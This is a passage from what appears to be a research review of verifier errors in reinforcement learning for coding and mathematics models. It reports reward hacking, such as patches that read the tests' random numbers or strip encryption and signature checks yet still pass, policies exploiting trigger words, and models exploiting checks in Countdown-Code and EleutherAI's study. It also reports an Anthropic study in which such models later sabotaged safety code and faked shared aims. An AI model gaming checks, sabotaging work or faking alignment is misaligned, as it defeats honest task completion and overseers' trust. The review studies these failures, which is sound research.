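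| Judged wrong | 60 (6.9%) | 26 (5.4%) |

A second AI model reviewed the SWE-smith differences without seeing the first model's verdicts. Both models judged the same 56 patches wrong (6.4%), and at least one judged 92 wrong (10.5%). No person labelled any of the cases. The shares would be slightly lower among all accepted patches, because Rajan left out the ones that matched the reference fix.

One of the wrong patches detected the random numbers that the tests used and returned answers from a stored table. Another passed the tests even though it removed the encryption and signature checks from a service that issues login tokens.

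These rates are well below the 26.1% for SWE-Gym, but Zhang and colleagues counted any confirmed damage to existing behaviour, while Rajan counted only faults that appeared on inputs from the problem report. The patches also came from different models and different kinds of task.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Tests taken from real projects also often reject valid work. In the SWE-Gym audit, AI models wrote alternative fixes that followed the problem report but differed from the reference fix in some detail. On 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), a test rejected an alternative that the models considered reasonable. About half of these cases involved behaviour not requested in the report. When the researchers added one sentence stating the missing requirement to one task, the 9-billion-parameter model went from passing none of its eight attempts to passing seven.

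OpenAI found the same problem in SWE-bench Verified, which people had screened in 2024 partly to remove such tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

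- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem report.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the report did not mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, so the overall rate is 16% if all the other tasks in the benchmark are sound. An audit of often-failed tasks is likely to find tests that reject correct work but overlook tests that accept wrong work, because a task with weak tests looks solved.

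OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, which covered the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and no longer recommends the benchmark.

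Most of these flaws again concern excessive tests or incomplete and misleading descriptions. The engineers judged that the main problem was tests accepting incomplete fixes in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents judged this to be the case in 4.1%. The maintainers later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. When Rajan tried to get wrong patches past the tests in a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, the tests for 23 tasks still accepted one.

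Both OpenAI audits examined benchmarks for evaluating models, so their percentages do not directly measure the error rate of any training reward. The same is true of an audit by Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve compared the results of SWE-bench Pro's tests with an AI judge's verdicts on 30 tasks. The tests accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time. DeepSWE's rates were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has an obvious interest in that comparison, but Rajan's independent check also found few errors: an AI review judged 12 of 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches wrong, or 0.9%.

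### Why answer-matching rules reject correct answers

In mathematics, false positives are much rarer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. They compared the checkers' verdicts with GPT-4o's, which closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample of 1,000.

Each checker had a precision of at least 99%, meaning that at least 99% of the answers it accepted were correct. The checkers' recall, the share of correct answers that they accepted, was lower. The table gives recall on four sets of mathematics problems and one set of general science questions.

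| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Average recall on mathematics, the share of correct answers that the checkers accepted, was between 86% and 93%. In one rejected answer, the model gave an angle as 45° where the stored answer was π/4. Recall was lower for stronger models because they solve harder problems, whose answers can take more complicated forms.

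The high precision partly reflects the strength of the model, for the reason shown in the first table. Suppose a model solves 80% of its problems, and a checker has 99% precision and 90% recall. The checker's false positive rate is then about 3.6%. If the checker kept that rate and the same recall on problems that a weaker policy solves only 1% of the time, its precision would drop to 20%.

The share of rejected answers that are correct also depends on how often the model is right. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. This does not mean that the checker rejected 38.5% of correct answers. If a model solves 80% of its problems, and the checker rejects 14% of its correct answers and all of its wrong ones, 36% of the rejected answers are correct.

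### Full stops and large numbers

Many rejections have little to do with mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checkers by rewriting 4,990 stored answers in ways that could not change their meaning. Every rewrite is correct by construction, so any rejection is an error, and no judge is needed to confirm it.

The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that they were supposed to handle. One library, Math-Verify, scored 53.8% in one configuration and 79.9% in another, and the two configurations disagreed on half of the cases. In the default configuration, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. For example, it accepted the fraction 1/2 written in LaTeX, the usual notation for formulas, but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The rewrites were artificial, so these percentages do not show how many answers a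 checker would reject in training, where a policy may rarely end an answer with a full stop.

Xin also tested wrong answers that were off by one. Three checkers rejected all of them. The fourth accepted them only when the stored answer was 10,000 or more, and then it accepted every one. This checker allows a relative error of one part in ten thousand so that rounding does not make a decimal answer wrong, which means it accepts 10,001 when the stored answer is 10,000.

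The fourth checker accepted 16% of the 1,287 off-by-one answers, which is the share of stored answers in the test that were at least 10,000. Its false positive rate would be 0% on a dataset with only small answers and 100% on one with only large answers. The error is systematic, so a policy that miscounted by one on a problem with a large answer would earn full reward every time.

### What decides the direction of the error

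A test suite accepts any program that passes all its tests, so it produces false positives when no test covers a fault. An answer-matching rule accepts only answers that it can match to a stored one, and it produces false negatives when it can't match equivalent forms, such as 45° and π/4. Wrong answers rarely equal the stored one, so the rule seldom accepts them.

The same reasoning explains the exceptions. Tests reject correct programs when they require something the task didn't specify, such as the name `get_annotation`. OpenAI notes that developers write such tests to confirm one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. Rules accept wrong answers when the match is too loose, as with the relative error, or when they check only a stand-in for the real goal, as with the lists of train labels described earlier.

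Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong work or reject correct work depends on what it checks and who built it. For example, tests written by a model to close loopholes can easily be too strict. In Rajan's experiment, 61.9% of such tests failed on the reference fix.

Model judges, which decide by reading the answer, have no such default, though most lean towards accepting. Gupta and Joshi report one judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, and another that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

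### Adding a model judge to the rule

Because rule-based checkers seldom accept wrong answers, Huang and colleagues kept the rule and added a model judge. The rule graded each answer first, and the judge graded only those the rule had rejected. They used this combination as the reward for a policy with 7 billion parameters.

With an ordinary small reasoning model as the judge, the policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rule alone. Training took about 26% longer.

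Training the same judge specifically to grade answers raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73% on a fixed set of answers that the rule had rejected. But as a reward, it was worse than the untrained judge. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward rose sharply while the share of answers that GPT-4o considered correct fell. The policy had learned to output a single opening brace or a long stretch of meaningless text, which the judge accepted. The policy's best score was 55.6%, almost the same as with the rule alone. On a second dataset, it reached 55.5%, compared with 58.7% with the rule.

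The untrained judge had similar weaknesses. It accepted 23.6% of the wrong answers Huang and colleagues gave it that consisted of empty symbols, such as a brace. They suspect the policy was too weak to discover this flaw during training.

Some judges were much harder to fool. xVerify, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of the wrong answers in the attacks the researchers highlight. When xVerify gave the second opinion in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

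## When do reward errors slow learning, and when do they take it over?

How reward errors affect training depends a lot on whether they are random or follow from what the policy writes. Random errors mostly slow learning. But if a verifier always accepts a certain kind of wrong output, the policy can learn to produce it, and training may then stop improving the policy or make it worse. An error rate measured on a fixed set of answers does not show how the errors will affect training. For example, Huang and colleagues trained a judge to grade more accurately, but it was a worse reward than the untrained judge.

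### How random errors weaken the signal

Call a verifier's false positive rate a and its false negative rate b, and suppose that neither depends on what a rollout contains. A correct rollout then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The gap between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

J is Youden's index, a statistic that equals 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses at random. With a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.1, correct rollouts receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.3, so J = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

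Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, put this into one formula:

average reward = J × intended reward + a

Every rollout gets the same extra *a*, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. This leaves the intended reward, shrunk by the factor *J*.

The errors also change σ, the standard deviation GRPO divides by. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. If the policy solves half of its attempts, this gap is 2 with a perfect verifier and about 1.2 with the verifier in the example. If it solves only 5%, the gap drops from about 4.6 to 1.3. A rare correct rollout gets a large advantage when it is the only one to pass, but a much smaller one when 30% of the wrong rollouts also pass. The same error rates therefore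 slow learning more on hard tasks.

Anyone who knew a and b could undo the shrinkage. Cai and colleagues subtract a from each reward and divide the result by J. In the example, a pass becomes 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17, and a fail becomes −0.3/0.6, or −0.5. The corrected rewards average 1 for correct rollouts and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the correction, because this kind of rescaling doesn't change the advantages it produces. The researchers therefore use the corrected rewards directly in the update. They report that policies trained with their corrections did almost as well at mathematics as policies trained on error-free rewards.

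### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues used J to predict where training ends up. They treat a policy as choosing among a few recurring ways of solving a task, some right and some wrong, and track the probability p that it chooses a wrong one. In the simplest version, with one right way and one wrong way, p changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Every factor except J is positive as long as p lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction:

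- If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns.
- If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall and only drifts with the luck of the sampling.
- If J is negative, wrong rollouts earn more than correct ones on average, and p rises towards 1.

Rad and colleagues find that as long as J is above zero, a smaller J slows learning but leads to the same end point. They estimate that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training without errors. The formula also implies that a policy that never writes a correct solution (p = 1) cannot start learning, however good the verifier is.

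To test the theory, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python tasks and reversed the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of 594 tasks. The table shows its accuracy after training, averaged over five runs per row.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
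| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose whenever J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was slightly negative. The runs stopped after two passes through the tasks, when the policies trained with reward errors were still less accurate than those trained without them. The results therefore support the predicted direction of learning, but not the claim that all policies with a positive J would eventually reach the same accuracy.

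The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because the formula divides J by σ. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives. Most rollouts are wrong at that stage, so a high false positive rate lets many of them pass, which raises σ.

A reward with J = 0 can also raise scores for reasons unrelated to correctness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which random rewards produced large gains on a mathematics benchmark. It attributes the gains to GRPO's limit on each update, which can favour some outputs over others even when the rewards carry no information.

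### How much random error did a coding model tolerate?

Plesner and colleagues found a higher tolerance for reward errors in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and evaluated it on 90 others. Each time a problem came up in training, there was a fixed probability that they would reverse the test results for all 16 of its rollouts together. That probability is both the false positive rate and the false negative rate, so reversing 20% of groups gives J = 0.6.

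Without reward errors, the policy's average score late in training was 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average stayed within one percentage point of that. It was 1.4 points lower with 25% reversed and 2 points lower with 30%. At 40%, the policy's best score was about 8 points below its best without errors, and at 50% it was about 30 points below.

The small differences are within the statistical uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it does not include the uncertainty from using only 90 problems. "Correct" here means passing MBPP's three tests, so even the error-free runs could still reward code with faults that those tests miss.

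The errors were also relatively mild. Reversing a whole group's rewards turns every advantage from A into −A. If this happens with probability q, the average advantage is (1 − 2q)A, which on average preserves the order of the rollouts. Reversing the verdict on each rollout separately scrambles the order within a group and seemed to do more harm. At an error rate of 10%, the policy's best score was 0.864 with separate reversals and 0.891 with whole-group reversals, though only two runs used separate reversals.

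The errors also had many chances to average out, because the researchers drew a new one each time a problem came up. With 48 problems per step and about 260 steps, that happened roughly 33 times per problem. Rad and colleagues went through their tasks only twice, which may partly explain why their policies lost more. A missing test in a test suite leaves the same gap all 33 times, so the errors it causes don't average out.

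Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with model judges, whose errors can depend on the code. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. This suggests that the policy was learning to earn reward from the judge instead of passing the tests, but each judge was used in only one run, and the score and reward were measured on different sets of problems.

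### Errors that repeat

The calculation of J assumes that all wrong rollouts are equally likely to pass, but with a test suite, some wrong programs always pass and others never do. The order-lookup function that crashes on a customer without orders always passes the thin tests, so the reward gap between correct programs and wrong ones like it is 0, whatever J is for wrong programs in general.

Suppose 20 of every 100 rollouts are correct, 8 crash when a customer has no orders and 72 return wrong dates. The tests reject only the programs that return wrong dates. They accept 8 of the 80 wrong programs, so the false positive rate is 10% and J is 0.9, which looks excellent. Now suppose training eliminates the wrong dates and leaves the other two kinds in the same proportion. About 71% of rollouts would be correct and 29% would crash. Every wrong program would now pass, so the false positive rate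 would be 100% and J would be 0. Every rollout would earn the same reward, so the policy would stop improving.

The policy has moved towards the mistakes that the verifier accepts, although the verifier itself has not changed. The outcome could be even worse. The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that, among solutions that earn the same reward, the kind that was most common at the start gradually crowds out the others. The crashing version would therefore take over if it started out more common than any one correct approach.

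Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The trigger is the feature of the output that makes the verifier wrong. A policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature, but it cannot influence a random error.

### "Certainly" and "python"

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built different errors into a verifier and compared their effects. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly, so they could train a policy on faulty rewards and still measure how often it was right. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps each.

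Some of the faulty verifiers made random errors. Others rejected correct answers that had a certain feature, such as a common formatting mark, or accepted wrong answers that either were close to the right number or contained a particular word. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that each trained model solved, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
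|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

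Before training, the models solved about 21% and 16% at the sampling temperature used in training.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could avoid whatever triggered them and still solve the problem. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than with a perfect verifier. But if a verifier rejected every answer to a whole class of problems, the policy would have no way to avoid rejection and would learn nothing about those problems.

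Progress stopped early when the verifier accepted near misses as correct. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all rollouts earned the same reward and the advantages vanished. The policy kept part of its skill because calculating properly can still produce an answer close to the right number.

The two trigger words had very different effects, although the verifier treated them the same way. With "Certainly", the Qwen model began its answers with that word and mostly calculated as before. With "python", it wrote what looked like a computer program, followed by a made-up result. Training reinforced both the word "python" and the way of answering that came with it, which did not work.

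### Why the starting error rate does not predict the outcome

Egashira and colleagues use conditional advantage to measure whether a trigger tends to appear in good or bad answers. It is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would have given the rollouts containing the trigger. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, so a perfect verifier would give each correct one +1 and each wrong one −1. If a trigger appears in three correct rollouts and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5. If it appears in one correct rollout and three wrong ones, it is −0.5.

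To see whether this number explained the results, they trained about 60 copies of OLMo3-7B, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in between 5% and 15% of the model's outputs before training. Here are four of them:

| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
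| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers, and progress stopped early because everything passed. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the outcome depended on how often the phrase appeared. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions to the model, and the policy learned to repeat those instructions without ever answering. "Let me verify" was rarer, and most correct answers did not contain it, so training made it rarer still. In that case, the policy ended up about as good as with a perfect verifier.

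The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common before training, so their verifiers started with similar false positive rates, yet the results were 68% and 2%. In another comparison, Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right number and restricted it to one side. This lowered its initial false positive rate, but the models, especially OLMo3-7B, ended up less accurate. The researchers suggest that the one-sided error pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

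The result also depends on the model being trained. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so it was unharmed by the verifier that accepted answers containing that word, a flaw that ruined the other two models. But it collapsed with most of the verifiers that accepted near misses, probably because it was already good at producing them. The consistency of the error matters too. When the verifier accepted answers with "python" only half the time, the models did not learn to use the word.

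Occasional access to a perfect verifier helped in some cases. Using one every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent an early stop, but preventing the collapse with "python" required using one every second step. The policies usually kept the trigger in their answers but also learned to calculate correctly.

These errors are artificial, and a real verifier may have several unidentified faults, which makes the conditional advantage hard to calculate in advance. The pattern was similar for a model with 32 billion parameters. Reward diverged from real success in the same way in Helff and colleagues' training run with the label check, a flaw that occurs in practice.

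### Honest mistakes and exploitation

A wrong program can pass because the policy tried to solve the task and made a mistake that no test covers, or because it exploited a weakness in the check instead of solving the task. Training reinforces both, but only the second is reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not count a program as exploitation just because it passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones.

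The researchers built an environment that makes exploitation easy to count. Models solve arithmetic puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target, but they can also earn the reward by interfering with the check. The researchers evaluate each solution separately, where the model can't interfere. A rollout that passes the check without solving the puzzle counts as exploitation.

Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to exploit the check. The other six got better at the puzzles, although they could have exploited the check in the same way.

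Many developers first train a model to imitate a stronger one, so Khalifa and colleagues tried that too. They collected 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the check. About 1.2% were exploits that o4-mini had produced without being asked to. After imitating these solutions, several models that had not previously learned to exploit the check did so during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited it in 96% of its outputs when it always chose the most probable token, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly exploited it. When the researchers removed the exploits and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, exploitation stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

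Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the policy already does sometimes, and the 1.2% was apparently enough to start from. This partly conflicts with the phrase experiment, in which rare triggers that accompanied wrong answers faded away. One possible reason is that the sums were easy to learn, so correct answers soon earned the reward more often than the trigger did. Khalifa and colleagues observed that some of their models began exploiting the reward after they had stopped improving at the puzzles.

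The habit also carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, where the models could see up to three tests per problem, an AI monitor classified 4% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passing programs as exploitation before any of this training and 41% after it. The monitor's classifications agreed only moderately to substantially with human judgments, so the exact shares are uncertain.

In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models learned to exploit weaknesses in verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions told them to look for weaknesses. The non-profit research group built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of deliberate weakness in the verifiers, along with a secure verifier for comparison. It trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in many different ways.

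In one run, EleutherAI measured exploitation by the gap between the rewards from the weak and the secure verifier. The gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the programs that contributed to it were honest but faulty attempts that passed because the weak verifier had too few tests. Such a gap therefore overstates the amount of reward hacking.

Model families also differed. EleutherAI trained several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the instructions asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded in about 35% of cases, so they were about equally able to find them. Without that request, the rate was about 25% for GPT-OSS 20B but below 5% for Qwen 3 32B. Together with the six models that resisted in *Countdown-Code*, this is good evidence that a weak verifier does not always lead to exploitation,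 at least in small models and short training runs.

When a model does learn to exploit its checks, the effects may reach beyond the tasks where it learned to do so. Khalifa and colleagues summarise a November 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude models learned to exploit the checks on programming tasks. In unrelated situations, the models later cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research code and pretended to share their developers' aims. Because these models had learned to exploit their checks, the study does not show that rewarding honest mistakes, such as the function that crashes on a customer without orders, has the same effect.

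## What happened when models were trained on weak and on strong tests?

Egashira and colleagues designed the errors in their verifiers themselves. To measure the effect of errors in an existing test suite, researchers have to train the same model twice on the same tasks, once with weak tests and once with stronger ones. Chuyifei Zhang did this with short Python problems in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and found almost no difference between the trained models. Other researchers used harder problems from programming competitions and found that better tests improved the trained models, though mostly by only a point or two.

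### The same tasks with 3 tests or 105

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 tasks from MBPP. In five runs, a program was rewarded if it passed the task's original tests, which averaged 3.1 per task. In five others, it had to pass the extra tests that the EvalPlus team generated for MBPP+, which averaged 105.4 per task. The two groups of runs were otherwise set up the same way. Every run used GRPO with eight rollouts per task for 400 steps, and each run in one group had the same random seed (the number that determines the software's random choices) as a run in the other.

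After training, each model wrote eight programs for each of 292 new tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. EvalPlus's extra tests graded the programs from both groups. Zhang then repeated the experiment with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

Before any results existed, Zhang preregistered the tasks, the number of runs and the criteria for judging the outcome of the main analyses. This stops a researcher from picking whichever analysis looks best afterwards. The exploratory analyses are weaker evidence because Zhang chose them after seeing the data. The table gives the main results for the Qwen model.

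| Result | Value | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the models trained on MBPP+ tests, on new tasks | 0.20 points (upper bound 0.75) | Yes |
| Rank correlation between an audit before training and false rewards during training | 0.80 | Yes |
| Extra reward from the original tests during training | 8.37 points | No |
| Share of falsely rewarded programs that were truly wrong | 47.57% | No |

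### Higher rewards, similar skill

With the original tests, about 58.8% of rollouts earned a reward during training, compared with 50.4% with the MBPP+ tests. The difference of 8.37 points comes almost entirely from programs that passed the original tests but failed the MBPP+ ones. They made up 8.82% of all rollouts, or about 15% of those that earned a reward. (One passage in the paper calls the 8.82% a share of rewarded rollouts, but the figures add up only if it is a share of all rollouts.)

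The extra reward did not show extra skill. On new tasks, the pass rate of the models trained on the original tests was 0.20 percentage points lower than that of the others. Zhang had set a criterion in advance, which was to rule out a loss of 1.5 points or more. The upper 95% confidence bound on the loss was 0.75 points, so the original tests met the criterion. They also met it with the other two models. For Llama, however, the results on the MBPP tasks alone did not rule out a larger loss, because they varied more between runs.

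The criterion was lenient, because training improved the model only slightly with either set of tests. The Qwen model's pass rate rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 1.5 points would have cancelled most of that gain, and a loss of 0.75 points would have cancelled about a third of it.

### Predicting where the false rewards fall

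Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each task and ran them on both sets of tests. A task's "leakiness" was the share of programs that failed the MBPP+ tests among those that passed the original tests. This audit predicted fairly well which tasks would later produce false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty. On the 77 tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the MBPP+ tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The correlation was 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for Llama.

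The audit requires the stronger tests, so a developer who can run it could train on those tests instead. It is more useful for deciding which tests to inspect first, since 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the false rewards. A clean result is less informative, because programs written during training later received false rewards on 74 tasks where the audit had found none.

### How many of the programs were wrong?

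Because the MBPP+ tests have defects of their own, Zhang classified all 2,821 falsely rewarded programs from the Qwen runs with written rules for each task and judged 1,342 of them, or 47.57%, to be truly wrong. The programs cluster in a few tasks, so the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. For most of the others, the tests were at fault or the task description left the answer open:

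- Task 806 asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters. For "Aaa" the answer is 1, but MBPP+ expects 0, because its reference solution overwrites the longest run it has found with the latest one. Of the 102 tests for this task, 48 expect answers that a correct program would not give.
- Task 267 specifies a whole number as input, but three tests use decimals such as 1000000.0, which crash programs written for whole numbers.
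- Task 771 asks whether the brackets in an expression balance. Of 81 falsely rewarded programs, 60 failed only on an empty text, a case that the description does not settle.

Some other programs, such as those for task 781, gave the right answers but were too slow for the large MBPP+ inputs.

The 47.57% depends on how thoroughly Zhang looked for defects in the tests. The share fell from 68.84% under the first set of rules to 59.91% under a later set as Zhang found more tests that rejected acceptable code. The final share was 45.37% for the DeepSeek model and 62.78% for Llama, whose programs Zhang examined least closely.

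If 47.57% is about right, about 7% of the programs that the original tests rewarded were truly wrong. MBPP+ would have withheld the reward from these and from a similar number of programs that were acceptable or at least not clearly wrong. The experiment therefore compares two flawed verifiers, since the original tests accept more wrong programs and MBPP+ rejects more acceptable ones.

### Did training teach the errors?

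Zhang concludes that training rewarded errors the model already made and did not teach it new ones. The share of rewarded programs that failed the MBPP+ tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. On the task with the most persistent false rewards, the 55 programs judged wrong all differed from one another, so the policy had not converged on a single trick.

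Zhang also collected new programs from the three models as they were before training, on 11 tasks with frequent false rewards. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common before training as after it among programs that passed only the original tests. The count is 7 or 10 if the three models' results are combined in other ways. But on two of these tasks, including task 267, Zhang classified every failure as the fault of the tests, so the outputs the models repeated there were not really errors.

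GRPO partly explains why false rewards did not become more common. As in Case A at the beginning, a wrong program that passes the tests gets the same advantage as a correct one in the same group, so training does not favor the wrong one. However, in 11.9% of groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the MBPP+ tests, so wrong programs received all of the positive advantage.

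In a preregistered follow-up, Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for longer, running 800 steps three times for each set of tests. Zhang found no growth in either model in the share of groups where only false positives earned a reward. This is fairly strong evidence of no growth for the DeepSeek model, but the follow-up would have missed a rise of about four percentage points in the Llama model 63% of the time.

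An error that exists before reinforcement learning can still become dominant, as the exploits did in some of Khalifa and colleagues' models. Zhang's finding that the errors did not spread is reassuring, but it may depend on the model, the tasks and the length of training.

### How far the result carries

All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks involve writing short functions. The results are therefore weak evidence about a large model that spends hours changing a software project. With five runs per group, the experiment also could not reliably detect a true difference of about 0.2 to 1.5 points.

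Grading on the new tasks also relied on finite, flawed tests. These were the same kind of tests as the strong training tests, so they should have favoured the models trained on those. That similarity therefore cannot explain why the lead was so small. But a test that rejects correct programs from both groups can hide a real difference between them.

The MBPP+ tests replaced the original ones instead of adding to them. On 313 of MBPP+'s 378 tasks, the two sets have no test in common, so a program could earn the "strong" reward and still fail an original test. This happened with only 1.25% of rewarded programs across the three models' main runs. When Zhang regraded the DeepSeek and Llama models on new tasks with both sets combined, the gap between the groups changed by at most about 0.1 points. Zhang had not kept the main Qwen model's programs, so they could not be regraded.

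The average may also hide losses on particular tasks. On 47 new MBPP tasks with leaky original tests, the Qwen models trained on MBPP+ tests were 1.60 points ahead. This exploratory result depends heavily on five tasks, and the DeepSeek models trained on MBPP+ tests were 1.39 points behind.

The paper is a preprint by one author, who discloses that language models ran the experiments and drafted the text. One person made the final decisions about which programs were wrong. But Zhang reports the project's failures, including two early checks of the classification. In the second check, evidence overturned 6 of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong, and Zhang then replaced the sampling with a review of every case. Readers have to take less on trust for the average result than for the 47.57%, because the average doesn't depend on judgements about individual programs.

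### Competition problems with harder tests

He, Choi and colleagues (2025) found a benefit from better tests in *HARDTESTGEN*. They built HardTests, a collection of about 26,600 competition problems. GPT-4o wrote some test inputs directly and wrote programs to generate larger ones, including inputs meant to break slow or careless solutions. The researchers took the expected outputs from human programmers' solutions and used them only if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs.

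One problem shows why special inputs matter. The task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes uphill, given the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row. A simple program tries every starting square and walks as far as it can. On random heights, each walk ends almost at once, so the program finishes quickly. If the heights fall steadily, every walk continues to the end of the row, and the program needs about 5 billion steps and runs out of time. This program passed the tests in TACO, an older collection of competition problems, and also passed large randomly generated tests.

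He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 problems that appear in both collections, once with TACO's tests and once with their own. Both runs used GRPO with the same settings. The researchers tested both resulting models on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems.

| Tests that supplied the reward | Solved in one attempt (pass@1) | Solved in ten attempts (pass@10) |
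|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| TACO | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The model trained on HardTests scored 2.5 points higher than the TACO model with a single attempt and 7.6 points higher, or about eight problems, with ten attempts. But training raised its single-attempt score by less than one point. The scores come from the best checkpoint within the first 100 steps of each run, and He and colleagues give no error margins.

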